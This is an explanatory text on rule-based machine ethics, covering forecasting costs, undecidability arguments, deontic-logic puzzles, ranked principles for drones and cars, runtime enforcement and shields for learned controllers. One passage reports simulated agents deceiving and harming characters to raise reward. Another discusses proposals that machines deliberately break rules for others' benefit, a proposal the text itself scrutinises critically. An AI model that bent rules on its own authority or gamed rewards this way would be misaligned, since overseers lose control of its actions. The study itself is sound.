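Real machines have no oracle and must predict outcomes themselves. One common tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows how the probability of each event depends on others. For example, rain makes a wet floor more likely, and a wet floor makes a fall more likely. Calculating exact probabilities in such networks, or even approximating them, is NP-hard, which in practice means that no known method is fast for every network. The calculation is quick if the events form a simple chain, as in the wet floor example.

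Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible and that developers should aim for the best decision their limited resources allow. These results describe the worst case, and he accepts that they may not matter much in practice when the number of actions is small. Four actions give only 64 ordered plans, and the tea robot's two actions, driving on and waiting, give four.

### Which rules are cheap to check

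Some rules avoid most of this computation. Stenseke cites an analysis by Lindner and colleagues of how hard it is to decide whether a given plan is morally permissible. If the rules forbid certain actions in themselves, such as lying, a program can check each action in turn, and the work grows only in proportion to the size of the problem.

Under utilitarianism, which judges a plan by its overall outcome, the same question is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. For principles based on avoiding harm, the question is co-NP-complete, which is probably easier but still hard. A single harmful case is enough to rule out a plan, but no known method can always find such a case quickly or show that none exists.

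A robot can check "never enter room 12" against a map, but to obey "never harm anyone" it has to predict what its actions will lead to. Stenseke adds that the computation needed to obey a rule against harm grows with the number of things the machine can do. Giving the machine fewer possible actions therefore reduces the computation needed for prediction and also removes some ways to cause harm.

The fastest controller looks up the action in a stored table, which takes the same short time however many entries there are. According to Stenseke, this works only if the machine recognises the situation correctly and the stored action is right every time that situation occurs. The robot that mistook a man for a coat stand did not meet the first condition. The exercise robot would not meet the second, because its stored action, showing the next exercise, is wrong for a patient with a strained shoulder.

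A lookup table also moves the forecasting earlier, because people have to work out the consequences when they fill it in. A complete table for 20 predicates would have 2²⁰ rows, more than a million. People can write a few general rules instead, but then each rule has to be right for thousands of rows that nobody has looked at individually.

### Breadth against depth

Designers can also make a forecast cheaper by leaving things out. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, analyse this choice using two quantities. The breadth b of a forecast is the number of people or groups it represents separately, plus the number of direct influences between them. Its depth H is the number of time steps it simulates. In their simplified model, the cost must stay within a budget B:

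αb + βbHᵖ ≤ B

Here α is the amount of resources needed to represent each item, β is the amount needed to simulate it, and p, which is at least 1, determines how fast resource use rises with depth. When the resource budget is large compared with αb, the greatest depth it allows is roughly proportional to b^(−1/p).

Suppose p = 1 and the tea robot can look ten seconds ahead when it shares the corridor with one man. The breadth is 3, counting two individuals and one influence between them. The robot then enters a lounge with ten residents, where everybody can affect everybody else. The breadth is now 66 (11 individuals plus 55 influences), and with the same computer the robot can look less than half a second ahead. It could look further ahead by treating the residents as a single group, but then it would have to treat them all the same way.

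Cutting either quantity can lead to the wrong action. In an example by Kanwal and colleagues, the moderators of an online platform are dealing with two extremists, two moderates and a "connector" between them. The moderators can sanction the extremists alone or the connector as well. The model predicts these values, where a number closer to zero is better:

| Steps simulated | Sanction extremists only | Sanction connector too |
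|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

Sanctioning the connector looks better over two steps but is worse over ten, because the backlash takes time to develop. If the model treats the extremists and the connector as one group, sanctioning only the extremists is not an option, however many steps the model forecasts. Kanwal and colleagues made up the network for illustration, so the example shows that a short forecast can reverse a decision but doesn't show how often this happens.

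In this framework, rules save work by excluding plans before the machine simulates them. If rules excluded 25 of the e-puck's 30 actions at each step, only 5 × 5 = 25 two-step plans would remain. They would take 250 simulated seconds, within the limit of 300.

But the rules may exclude more plans with each extra person and each extra step, and eventually there may be none left. In a busy lounge, every route to a resident's armchair might bring the hot tea within half a metre of somebody walking. The robot then needs a priority order for its rules or a safe way to abandon the task. Kanwal and colleagues associate rule-based ethics with tight rules and limited scope, though they describe their map of ethical theories as schematic.

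### Does the halting problem rule out moral machines?

Some arguments against moral machines start from the halting problem and would apply even if computing power were unlimited. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker would be wrong about that program.

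*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (Passamonti, 2024) applies this result to a military drone. The drone is about to strike an airbase when civilians gather near the target, so it has to reconsider. No checking machine can guarantee that the drone's reasoning will ever end. If it doesn't end, the drone reaches no new decision and so goes ahead with the strike. Passamonti concludes that machines that infer their moral principles from data cannot be moral agents. He leaves open how far the argument applies to machines with hand-written rules.

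Turing's theorem shows that no single checker can tell whether every program stops, but engineers can still prove that a particular program does. The consequence engine stops because it simulates only 30 actions, for ten seconds each. Passamonti's drone is dangerous mainly because it attacks by default. Its designers could also add a timer that makes it turn away unless its program approves the strike again within half a second.

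Passamonti could reply that a drone that obeys a timer has not made a moral decision. That might count against calling the drone a moral agent, but the timer would still protect the civilians. He also assumes that a human operator would always reach a decision, which is doubtful because people sometimes freeze under pressure.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, argue that no program can check, for every possible AI system, whether its outputs will always be acceptable. They base this on Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to other facts about what programs do. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes this use of the theorem and argues that the theorem cannot in general settle whether anyone can determine that a machine is moral or contained.

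Melo and colleagues argue that no check can work for arbitrary systems, but they show that one is possible for systems that always stop. If the input has a fixed length of L bits, a checker can try all 2ᴸ inputs. An agent that runs such a system in a loop may never stop, so they suggest adding a counter that ends the loop after a set number of steps.

A check that is possible in principle may still take far too long. A controller whose rules depend only on 20 predicates has about a million possible inputs, and an ordinary computer can test them all quickly. A black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, too many for any computer to test one by one. This kind of check is therefore much more practical for the rules than for the camera software that supplies their predicates. Researchers have also formally verified a model of Winfield's consequence engine.

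Melo and colleagues also propose a less demanding method, which checks each output as the system produces it and replaces any unacceptable one with a default. This works only if an acceptable default exists for every input. Waymo's default of stopping to wait for a remote worker was not acceptable during the San Francisco power cut.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026), a reply to Melo and colleagues, accepts that checking one fixed, finite system is possible in principle. But it argues that no algorithm can determine in general whether a safe system will stay safe after it modifies itself. This is a serious limit for machines that rewrite their own code. Designers of a rule-based controller can avoid this limit by preventing the machine from changing its own rules or forecasting software, and by repeating the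 checks whenever people change them. Waymo's school-bus fault appeared after people made such a change.

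## Deciding between rules that conflict

Even a robot with perfect forecasts can find that every action breaks a rule. In the busy lounge, the tea robot breaks the hot-drink rule if it drives to the armchair and the delivery rule if it waits for the room to clear. Its designers have to decide in advance what it should do, and the right answer depends on how the trouble arose:

- **Two duties collide.** In the lounge, both rules are sound and both apply, but the robot cannot obey both. It needs a ranking or some other way to choose.
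- **Nobody foresaw an exception.** A rule bans the robot from entering a bedroom without permission. It hears a thud inside, asks whether the resident is all right and gets no answer. The authors of the rule would have made an exception if they had thought of this.
- **A breach creates a new duty.** The robot spills tea on the floor, which it should not have done, and now it ought to warn people about the puddle. It would have no such duty if it had obeyed the first rule.

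### Duties that follow a breach

The puddle problem causes trouble in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, even though it looks like the easiest of these problems. In the standard version, O(p) means that p ought to be true. If O(p) and O(p → q) both hold, then so does O(q). O(p) and O(¬p) can never both hold.

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published a puzzle about a man who ought to go and help his neighbours. Moved to the care home, it has four statements:

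1. The robot ought to bring a resident her tea: O(b).
2. It ought to be that, if the robot brings the tea, it announces that tea is coming: O(b → a).
3. If the robot does not bring the tea, it ought not to announce it: ¬b → O(¬a).
4. The robot does not bring the tea: ¬b.

All four statements could easily be true together, but 1 and 2 imply O(a), while 3 and 4 imply O(¬a), which is a contradiction. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a controller that reasoned this way could derive any duty, including a duty to pour the tea on the floor.

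Rewriting the statements doesn't help much. If statement 3 becomes O(¬b → ¬a), the contradiction disappears, but the new version already follows from statement 1, and the robot still has a duty to announce tea it isn't bringing. If statement 2 becomes b → O(a), it is true merely because the robot didn't bring the tea. "If the robot brings the tea, it ought to set fire to the curtains" would be true for the same reason.

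Defeasible rules avoid this. A defeasible rule supports a conclusion by default, but the program withdraws the conclusion if a stronger rule supports the opposite. A rule applies only when its "if" part is met. Since the robot has not brought the tea, the rule about announcing it does not apply, and the rule about keeping quiet does. The duty to bring the tea remains in force, so the log shows a breach.

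An exception clause would not work here. "Bring the tea, unless you have not brought it, in which case keep quiet" cancels the original duty, so a robot that never brought the tea would have broken no rule. The fallback duty should apply only once the robot has breached the original duty or can no longer avoid breaching it. Otherwise, the robot could treat its own future failure as a fact and switch to the fallback while it could still bring the tea.

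Dennis, Fisher and colleagues point out in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* that a ranking of principles serves a different purpose from Chisholm's fallback duties. Fallback duties come into force only after a breach, whereas ranked principles are all in force at once. A ranking can settle the conflict in the lounge, but somebody still has to write the rule about the puddle.

### A strict ranking and an emergency landing

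The same four researchers built ETHAN, a program that makes high-level decisions for an uncrewed aircraft. It normally follows plans that engineers have already checked against the Rules of the Air, the aviation equivalent of the highway code. If no such plan is available, or those it tried have failed, it calls a separate planner to generate new routes. The planner labels each route with the principles it might break, and ETHAN chooses between the routes using a strict ranking.

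Formally, its ethical policy is a pair

Pol = ⟨E, ≥⟩,

where E is a finite set of principles and ≥ is a total order on them. "Total" means that any two principles can be compared, though they may tie. Every policy also includes a dummy principle that no plan can break, which ensures that breaking any real principle ranks as worse than breaking none.

To compare two plans, ETHAN looks first at the most serious principle that each would break. If these are equally serious, it counts the breaches at that rank, and if the counts match, it moves down to the next rank. In one scenario the aircraft is low on fuel and cannot find a safe landing site. The planner offers three sites, and a 1 in the table marks a principle that landing there might break. The number after each principle is its rank, with 5 the most serious:

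| Landing site | People (5) | Critical infrastructure (4) | Objects on the ground (3) | Low-flying rule (2) | Own aircraft (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field with power lines | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Field with people | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Empty public road | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The comparison goes column by column from left to right, as in alphabetical order. The first column rules out the field with people. The other two sites tie on infrastructure, but only the field with power lines has a 1 for objects on the ground, so the aircraft lands on the road.

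The result depends on how finely people divide the principles. The later *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) uses only four: people, animals, the aircraft itself and property. Landing under the power lines and landing on the road then each break only the property principle, so they tie, and the ranking allows the aircraft to choose the power lines. A tie can be worse than a poor choice if it keeps a machine from deciding, as with the robot that wavered between two rescues.

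ETHAN also checks only whether a plan breaks a principle, not how badly. It therefore ranks a field with one person in it the same as a field with fifty.

### What the model checking established

The researchers tested their first prototype with model checking in a different scenario, where an intruder flies straight at the aircraft. The Rules of the Air require a right turn, but the intruder keeps coming. The aircraft can then turn left, which breaks the right-turn rule, return to base, which risks a collision with another aircraft, or make an emergency landing, which also risks hitting objects on the ground. The model allowed each plan to succeed or fail and the intruder to appear or vanish at any point.

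Each check took less than half a minute and covered 54 states. Together, they showed that whenever the aircraft chose a plan that broke some principle, every plan it had not yet tried broke one at least as serious. For the landing scenario, the researchers later checked every combination of available sites and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft would land on the road only if no empty field was available.

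These results are proven, but they don't show that the labels are correct. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) states that the program picks the most ethical plan available "to the best of its beliefs". If the planner misses a family having a picnic and labels their field empty, the aircraft lands there and the proof still holds. The researchers wrote the prototype's routes and labels by hand.

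The proof would also hold for a bad ranking, and the prototype paper contains one. In its first scenario, an uncrewed aircraft's brakes fail on a runway. Turning left may damage the aircraft and the runway lights, turning right may damage the aircraft and hit a member of staff, and a crewed aircraft is straight ahead. The text ranks a collision with the crewed aircraft as worst (4) and damage to the uncrewed aircraft as mildest (1), so the uncrewed aircraft turns left. The printed code reverses these numbers, so the same selection rule would send it straight into the crewed aircraft as the "most ethical" choice. This is probably an error in the listing, since the reported behaviour is correct, but proving that the program follows its ranking would not reveal it.

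Dennis and Fisher therefore recommend two kinds of check. The first verifies that the program follows its ranking, and the second tests whether it does what people want in specific situations where they know what that is. Testing whether the aircraft avoids the crewed aircraft when its brakes fail would have exposed the reversed numbers at once.

### Rulebooks for driverless cars

A driverless car breaks minor rules far more often than an aircraft makes an emergency landing, so the severity of each violation matters. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the method that the driverless-car company nuTonomy used. Each rule is a function r that gives every possible outcome x a number r(x) ≥ 0, where 0 means full compliance. For a speed limit, the number could be the time the car spends above it. For a rule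 against hurting people, the number could be the kinetic energy that a crash transfers to human bodies, so a car that cannot avoid a collision would still slow down to reduce it.

A rulebook is a finite set of such rules with a priority order that can be partial, leaving some pairs unranked. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x breaks more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x breaks less.

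Suppose an obstacle partly blocks the car's lane, and a solid line separates the lane from the next one. The car can stop behind the obstacle, squeeze past inside the lane, or cross the line on a shorter or a longer path. In this table, 1 means that the path breaks the rule:

| Path | Do not get stuck | Do not cross the line | Keep clear of the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: stop behind it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
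| B: squeeze past | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C: cross, shorter path | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D: cross, longer path | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the example rulebook, not getting stuck has the highest priority and keeping the path short has the lowest. The rules about the line and the obstacle lie in between and are not ranked against each other. B, C and D are all better than A, and C is better than D because it is shorter. B and C cannot be compared, because each obeys the unranked rule that the other breaks. If people rank the obstacle rule above the line rule, the order from best to worst is C, D, B, A. If they rank the line rule higher, it is B, C, D, A. The researchers tested both rankings on the planning software of a Renault Zoe test car. It planned a path across the line when the obstacle rule ranked higher and stayed in the lane when the line rule did.

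Another of their tests shows how much a single ranking can change. They made the planner believe that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could slow by at most 3.5 metres per second every second, so it needed

9.5² ÷ (2 × 3.5) ≈ 12.9 metres

to stop. A collision was unavoidable. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved into the other lane, because the longer path gave the car more room to brake and it would hit more slowly. When collisions that were the car's own fault ranked above those caused by somebody else, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving on the wrong side.

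Under the second ranking, the car will crash at a higher speed if that avoids blame. If the order is strict, the gentlest collision that is the car's fault counts as worse than the most violent one that is not. A manufacturer worried about lawsuits may well want this ranking, but the people in either vehicle probably would not.

### How large a rulebook gets

nuTonomy's working code had about 15 rules, for a car with a limited operating domain. Censi and colleagues estimate that complete coverage of the driving rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, down to rare ones such as not scaring farm animals. This is an informed guess by engineers who had written a small rulebook, rather than a count of a finished large one.

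A set of 200 rules has 200 × 199 ÷ 2 = 19,900 pairs that might conflict. The researchers propose sorting the rules into about a dozen ranked groups, which leaves only 66 pairs of groups to put in order. For rules of equal rank within a group, they allow a weighted sum, which multiplies each rule's score by a number and adds the results.

Adding rules later is harder. The researchers prove that a new rule is certain to preserve all existing preferences between outcomes if it goes at the bottom of the order. A rule placed higher up can reverse choices that people have already checked and approved. But the rules that people discover after an accident are seldom the least important ones. Waymo, for example, changed the order near the top when it updated its software to put staying stopped for a school bus ahead of getting out of the way.

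### Ranking compared with adding up

Why not use weighted sums for everything? Consider a care home that counts two harms, scalds and minutes of waiting. It can use a strict ranking with scalds first, or it can add the harms up and treat one scald as equal to 1,000 minutes. Its robot faces two decisions on different days:

| Day | Action | Expected scalds | Minutes waited | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
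| Quiet | Deliver | 0.000001 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Quiet | Cancel the round | 0 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Crowded | Deliver | 1 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Crowded | Cancel the round | 0 | 1,200 | 1,200 |

A robot using the strict ranking cancels the round on both days. On the quiet day, 20 residents each wait an hour to avoid a one-in-a-million risk, which most people would find absurd. A robot using the weighted sum delivers on both days, and on the crowded day it scalds somebody so that the others can have their tea on time, which is much worse.

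If the home raised the weight of a scald to a million minutes, the sum would give the sensible answer on both days. But enough small benefits can outweigh any fixed weight. A software setting that saved two minutes on each of 600,000 deliveries but caused one scald would still score better than no change, because it would save 1.2 million minutes. That result is less obviously wrong, since people accept similar trades when they set speed limits.

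A threshold can repair a strict ranking. If a risk below one in 100,000 counts as zero, both actions on the quiet day tie on scalds and the waiting time decides. The clearance rule in the Renault tests worked this way, because its score dropped to zero once the car passed at a set distance. Without thresholds, the lower rules would hardly ever matter, because exact ties between measured quantities are rare. But small risks add up. If 1,000 homes each made 100 deliveries a day at a risk of one in a million, one person would be scalded about every ten days, although no delivery had broken the rule.

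Dennis and Fisher also object that optimising several scores at once makes decisions harder to explain and verify. The explanation "It avoided the field because there were people in it" is easier to argue with than a total score of 1,200. A ranking with thresholds seems better for a handful of serious harms that a machine can nearly always avoid. Adding up scores suits minor matters such as comfort and delay, where a wrong weight does little damage.

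### Breaking a rule for somebody else's benefit

A ranking of rules can handle an unforeseen case only if some higher-ranked principle happens to cover it. A self-driving car may cross a double white line to avoid a crash because avoiding crashes ranks above obeying road markings. But a care robot that ranks privacy above everything except confirmed emergencies will stay outside a bedroom after detecting a thud inside, because the thud alone does not confirm an emergency.

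Ramanayake, Wicke and Nallur (2021), in *Immune Moral Models?*, argue that machines should sometimes deliberately break a rule to benefit others, as medical staff do when a protocol doesn't fit the patient. One of their examples is a care robot that cannot tell whether a resident is asleep or unconscious. Its designers could write an exception that lets it check after ten minutes without movement. The researchers expect any list of such exceptions to be incomplete, and want a separate process, modelled on human judgment, that can challenge the rules.

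To learn when people accept this kind of rule-breaking, they surveyed 156 people. Each imagined volunteering at a Covid vaccination centre that had to follow a public schedule. The volunteer could instead give some doses to young local celebrities, who would persuade sceptics to get vaccinated. That would help 300 people whose immune systems ruled out a vaccine, but others would have to wait two more weeks. The researchers varied who had to wait:

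| Who waits | Risk from waiting | Largest share of people to delay | Smallest share of sceptics to convince | Willingness to break the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontline health workers | High | 22% | 33% | 2.10 |
| People over 75 | Medium | 35% | 43% | 2.47 |
| People aged 50 to 75 | Low | 50% | 44% | 3.02 |

The figures are averages, and the last column comes from a six-question scale. People were clearly less willing to break the rule when doing so endangered others more. The benefit they demanded did not differ significantly between the groups.

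The researchers conclude that people are not simply maximising total benefit, because a utilitarian would give the doses to the celebrities in every case. This doesn't follow, because a utilitarian would also count the health workers who might die while waiting, and would become more reluctant as that risk rose, just as the respondents did. The survey also required an answer between 1 and 100 for the share of people to delay, so nobody could answer "none". And in the story a government official offers the volunteer the scheme, so some respondents may not have seen it as breaking a rule. The survey is reasonable evidence that people care about the harm to those who lose out, but it doesn't show how many would accept a machine that breaks rules.

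Two of the researchers, Ramanayake and Nallur, have since tested the idea in simulation. In *Implementing Pro-social Rule Bending in an Elder-care Robot Environment*, they report that a care robot that could bend its rules upheld values such as autonomy better, without doing less for the residents' welfare. This makes the idea worth pursuing, but a simulation contains only the situations its programmers thought of, and rule-bending is meant for the ones they did not foresee. Paster, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023*, propose a related framework, "intelligent disobedience", in which a care-home robot deliberates before carrying out an ethically doubtful instruction.

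A machine that is allowed to break rules may break them for the wrong reasons. *PAVE* (2026), a study of rule-breaking among simulated agents, describes a 2023 experiment in which software agents played 134 text adventures and deceived and harmed other characters whenever it increased their reward. A designer who lets a machine decide when to break a rule has to trust its judgment, and one of the main reasons to write rules is to avoid having to do that.

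Ramanayake and colleagues also suggest a safer use for the same process, which is to treat repeated attempts to override a rule as a sign that the rule needs changing. The robot outside the bedroom could call a nurse and record that it would otherwise have gone in. After a dozen such records, the home could write the missing exception, and the robot would never have broken a rule on its own authority. This works when a nurse can arrive in time, but not for a car that has half a second to decide whether to cross a line.

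### Who sets the order

Censi and colleagues regard only one priority as settled, which is that human safety comes first. They think national or even global regulation should set the other priorities about safety and liability, after an informed public debate, and that engineers should not choose them. Manufacturers could then rank the remaining rules as they like.

A partial order lets people rank the rules they agree on and leave the rest open, but the car still has to act when unranked rules conflict. In nuTonomy's process, developers resolved the remaining ambiguities until they had a total order. If public debate doesn't settle whether crossing a line is worse than passing close to a cyclist, the engineers decide. A regulator could at least require them to publish how they filled the gaps.

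Voting doesn't always produce a ranking either. Suppose a care home asks three equally large groups to rank autonomy, privacy and safety:

- Residents: autonomy, privacy, safety.
- Staff: safety, autonomy, privacy.
- Families: privacy, safety, autonomy.

Two of the three groups put autonomy above privacy, two put privacy above safety, and two put safety above autonomy. These majority preferences form a cycle, so no ranking agrees with all three. The home needs another procedure, such as letting residents decide about their own rooms, and people can disagree about which procedure to use.

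Some researchers would keep machines from acting on their own wherever people disagree about what is right. Tolmeijer and colleagues report the objection that not acting is also a choice with moral consequences, and gives up whatever good the machine could do. The strength of this objection depends on the machine. A medication robot that leaves a hard case to the doctor usually loses a few minutes, while a robotaxi that stops in the road can hold up an ambulance.

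Even when people agree completely on the values, the system may not behave as they want. Dennis and Fisher describe a smart home that could switch on the lights and tell people to evacuate. Its software used the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology that forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. The designers gave people's safety a value of 10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lights use electricity. Few people would object to either number. But when a fire broke out in the dark, people needed the lights to find their way out. The software ruled out the evacuation because it treated the lights as a bad effect used to achieve a good one.

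The team that built the system could not agree on how to fix it. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a separate consequence of the lights being on, rather than as a step towards safety. The house could then evacuate.

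## Blocking or replacing actions while the machine runs

With better values, the smart home would approve the evacuation, but some part of the system would still have to switch on the lights. A rule only states what a machine ought to do, so the system also needs enforcement to make the machine do it.

Deontic logic allows for the gap between them. O(p) and ¬p can both be true, as when the tea robot ought to keep its distance from the man with the walking frame but passes him at 20 centimetres. An enforcement mechanism should make that combination impossible. Engineers often write down what it must guarantee in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as G ("at every moment") to ordinary logic. For the tea robot they could write

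G(person within half a metre → wheels stopped).

Such a guarantee rules out breaches, so it is a poor way to express duties that arise after a breach. If a robot is guaranteed never to spill tea, a second guarantee that it warns people after a spill adds nothing. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) describes temporal logic as ideal for straightforward safety constraints but less suited to legal and ethical norms.

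A machine can also guarantee only what its own actions control. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, separates the actions an agent chooses from those that come from its environment. No software can guarantee that nobody comes within half a metre of the tea robot, because the man can walk up to it while it is parked. But if the software brakes early enough, it can ensure that the wheels have stopped by the time he gets there. A robot that never leaves its charger also satisfies the formula, because constraints of this kind, as Sifakis adds, prevent bad outcomes but don't ensure progress.

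### Four ways to intervene

When the tea robot's planner proposes to drive on past the man, an enforcement component can respond in several ways:

- Veto. The component withholds the command and puts nothing in its place, as Arkin's ethical governor does with lethal force. This is enough if the robot is standing still. If it is already moving, the previous command may remain in force, and the robot keeps rolling.
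- Substitution. The component sends a different command, such as "stop". *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of overriding a learned controller's choice with "turn right". Somebody has to make sure that the replacement is safe too.
- A required extra action. The component adds something that the planner never proposed, such as alerting a nurse. A filter cannot do this, because it only removes options from a list.
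- A request for new options. The component returns the proposal and asks for others, as ETHAN does when its aircraft has run out of approved plans. This keeps the task alive but takes time, and the planner may have nothing better to offer.

An intervention can also change the machine itself. In *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, Costantini (2020) proposes agents that check themselves while they run. When a required property does not hold, they take countermeasures, which can include replacing one of their own software components. She argues that checks before deployment are not enough for agents that learn, or for systems that other agents can join at any time.

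### When no permitted action is left

Suppose the care home adds a rule that the robot must never stop in a fire doorway. The robot is halfway through one when the man comes within half a metre. If it drives on, it breaks the distance rule, and if it stops, it breaks the new rule. The component can't resolve this with a veto because it would have to veto both actions, and the planner has no others to send.

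A priority order can settle this if somebody has ranked the two rules. Otherwise the machine needs a default, which is usually to stop. Stopping is safe when the machine can come to rest quickly and nothing gets worse while it stands still. A vacuum cleaner nearly always meets both conditions. The tea robot usually does too, unless it would block a fire door during a fire. A car on a motorway meets neither condition, and an aeroplane in flight cannot stop.

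A machine can also move from one group to the other. A robot arm can freeze while stacking boxes, but if it is lifting a patient out of bed, it should lower the patient first. Its designers therefore need a fallback for each stage of the task rather than a single stop command.

Many of these dead ends begin with an earlier action that was permitted. The tea robot could have waited until the far side of the fire door was clear. To prevent the dilemma, the enforcement component has to look more than one action ahead.

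### A monitor, a rule model and an executor

The nine rules for the robot in the diabetes rehabilitation centre mostly require extra actions. De Sanctis and colleagues enforce them with a system called SLEEC@run.time, which runs alongside the robot's own software in a loop:

1. The monitor reads the robot's sensor data and turns it into the conditions that the rules mention, such as "the user is not exercising".
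2. When a condition changes, the enforcer passes it to the rule model, an executable version of the nine rules. The model returns the obligations that now apply, with any delay or deadline.
3. The executor translates each obligation into tasks and sends them to the robot's behaviour manager, which carries them out ahead of whatever it had planned.

The behaviour manager can switch tasks only when the robot is in a stable state. A robot carrying a tray, for example, might have to put it down before fetching the nurse. People can also load a new rule model while the robot is running, so changing the rules doesn't require changing the rest of the software.

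De Sanctis and colleagues divide the situations the robot can be in into three regions. In the "ethics-respectful" region, no rule is triggered. In the "ethics-critical" region, at least one rule is triggered, and the robot can return to the first region by fulfilling its obligations. In the "ethics-disregarding" region, the robot cannot return, because it has no rules, because its rules miss something important, or because it fails to do what they require.

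These names suggest more than their definitions support. A patient who is ready to start training triggers the rule about greeting patients, which puts the robot in a "critical" state although nothing is wrong. The enforcer also cannot detect anything the rules miss. If no rule mentions crying, it would classify a robot that ignores a crying patient as fully respectful.

### What 750 correct answers show

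The researchers tested the system on 750 cases with randomly generated values for the conditions. A program running on a small wheeled robot fed these values to the monitor and recorded the tasks the monitor returned. The tasks matched the expected obligation in every case.

The inputs were simulated, so the result doesn't show whether the robot could tell from camera images that a patient was exercising or in pain. It is strong evidence that the software applies the rules as its authors read them. The expected answers came from that same reading, in which the robot stops at the first false clause, so showing the next exercise to a patient who finished her set with a strained shoulder would count as correct.

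The delay from a change in conditions to the arrival of the obligation averaged 76.1 milliseconds and ranged from 63 to 104. The enforcer's processing accounted for 43.6 milliseconds of this, but evaluating the rules took only 1.7. During the average delay, a robot moving at 1 metre per second travels

1 × 0.0761 ≈ 0.08 metres,

and a car moving at 30 metres per second travels

30 × 0.0761 ≈ 2.3 metres.

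Eight centimetres is tolerable for a tea robot with a margin of half a metre. For the car, 2.3 metres is small compared with the 60 metres or more it needs to brake from that speed, but it could still determine whether the car hits somebody. The real delay would also be longer, because the measurement leaves out the time needed to recognise the situation and reach a stable state.

The delay grows with the size of the rule set. The researchers generated 110 artificial rule sets, each with 10 to 60 rules and 2 to 20 clauses per rule, and ran 50 cases on each set. Evaluation time rose roughly with the number of clauses to the power of 2.07, so doubling the clauses made evaluation take about four times as long. The nine rules have 23 clauses in total. A test set about the size of the largest published one, which has 39 rules for a car, took 15 milliseconds, and sets with about 300 clauses took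 just under 300 milliseconds.

De Sanctis and colleagues consider much larger rule sets unlikely in practice, but nuTonomy's engineers thought a complete set of driving rules would contain about 200. At one or two clauses per rule, that makes about 300 clauses. With that many, a car moving at 30 metres per second would travel up to 9 metres while the system computed what to do. The system is a research prototype, so faster code could probably shorten this distance considerably.

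The researchers also ran the exercise rule on ARI, a real humanoid robot. When the rule's conditions were met, ARI displayed an exercise and asked the user how to proceed. This shows the software can drive a physical robot, but the test covered only one of the nine rules. The ARI version also lacks time limits, so it cannot yet carry out the mealtime rule, under which the robot gently wakes a sleeping patient and alerts a nurse if the patient hasn't woken within five minutes.

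In the timing tests, the enforcer ran on a separate computer connected by Wi-Fi. If the connection failed, the robot would receive no obligations and would presumably carry on with its own plan. If the robot instead relied on a component that has to approve every action, it would do nothing without a connection. Which is better depends on whether stopping is safe.

### Shields around a learned controller

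Many robots now use a controller trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with numerical rewards) to propose actions. Engineers can still restrict those actions with written rules.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, describe a shield, a component that keeps a learning agent from taking unsafe actions. It can be placed before the agent, where it provides a list of safe actions to choose from, or after the agent, where it replaces an action only if it is unsafe. In both positions, it should interfere as little as possible. The shield works during and after training, and its guarantee doesn't depend on how well the agent has learned.

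A program computes the shield in advance by solving a game between the machine and its environment, which may make any move the model allows. The program finds every state from which the machine can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does. The shield then permits only actions that keep the machine in these states.

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate why this matters with a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before the edge. Made concrete, suppose the car can reduce its speed by one unit per step and then moves forward by that many squares. At speed 4, braking as hard as possible takes it

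3 + 2 + 1 = 6 squares.

At speed 4 with only five free squares left, the car is still on the road but can no longer stop in time. A filter that checked only the next step would approve braking to speed 3 and then to speed 2, but on the following step it would find no permitted action. The shield would never have let the car reach this state.

To look ahead like this, the shield needs a finite model of the environment. The model can be coarse and leave out anything irrelevant to the safety rule, but it must include everything relevant that the real environment could do. If the road is icy and the car needs two steps to lose one unit of speed, but the model doesn't account for this, the real car goes over the edge even though the proof holds for the model. If the model allows too much, such as pedestrians jumping in front of the car from anywhere at any moment, no moving car is safe in the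 model and the shield keeps the car parked.

### A supervisor for Pac-Man

A normative supervisor works without a model of how the environment changes. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, placed one around a learned controller for the arcade game Pac-Man. The controller moves Pac-Man through a maze with two ghosts and wins by eating all the food pellets. Eating a "power pellet" scares the ghosts for a while, during which Pac-Man can eat them for 200 points each. The researchers added a "vegan" rule that forbids eating ghosts.

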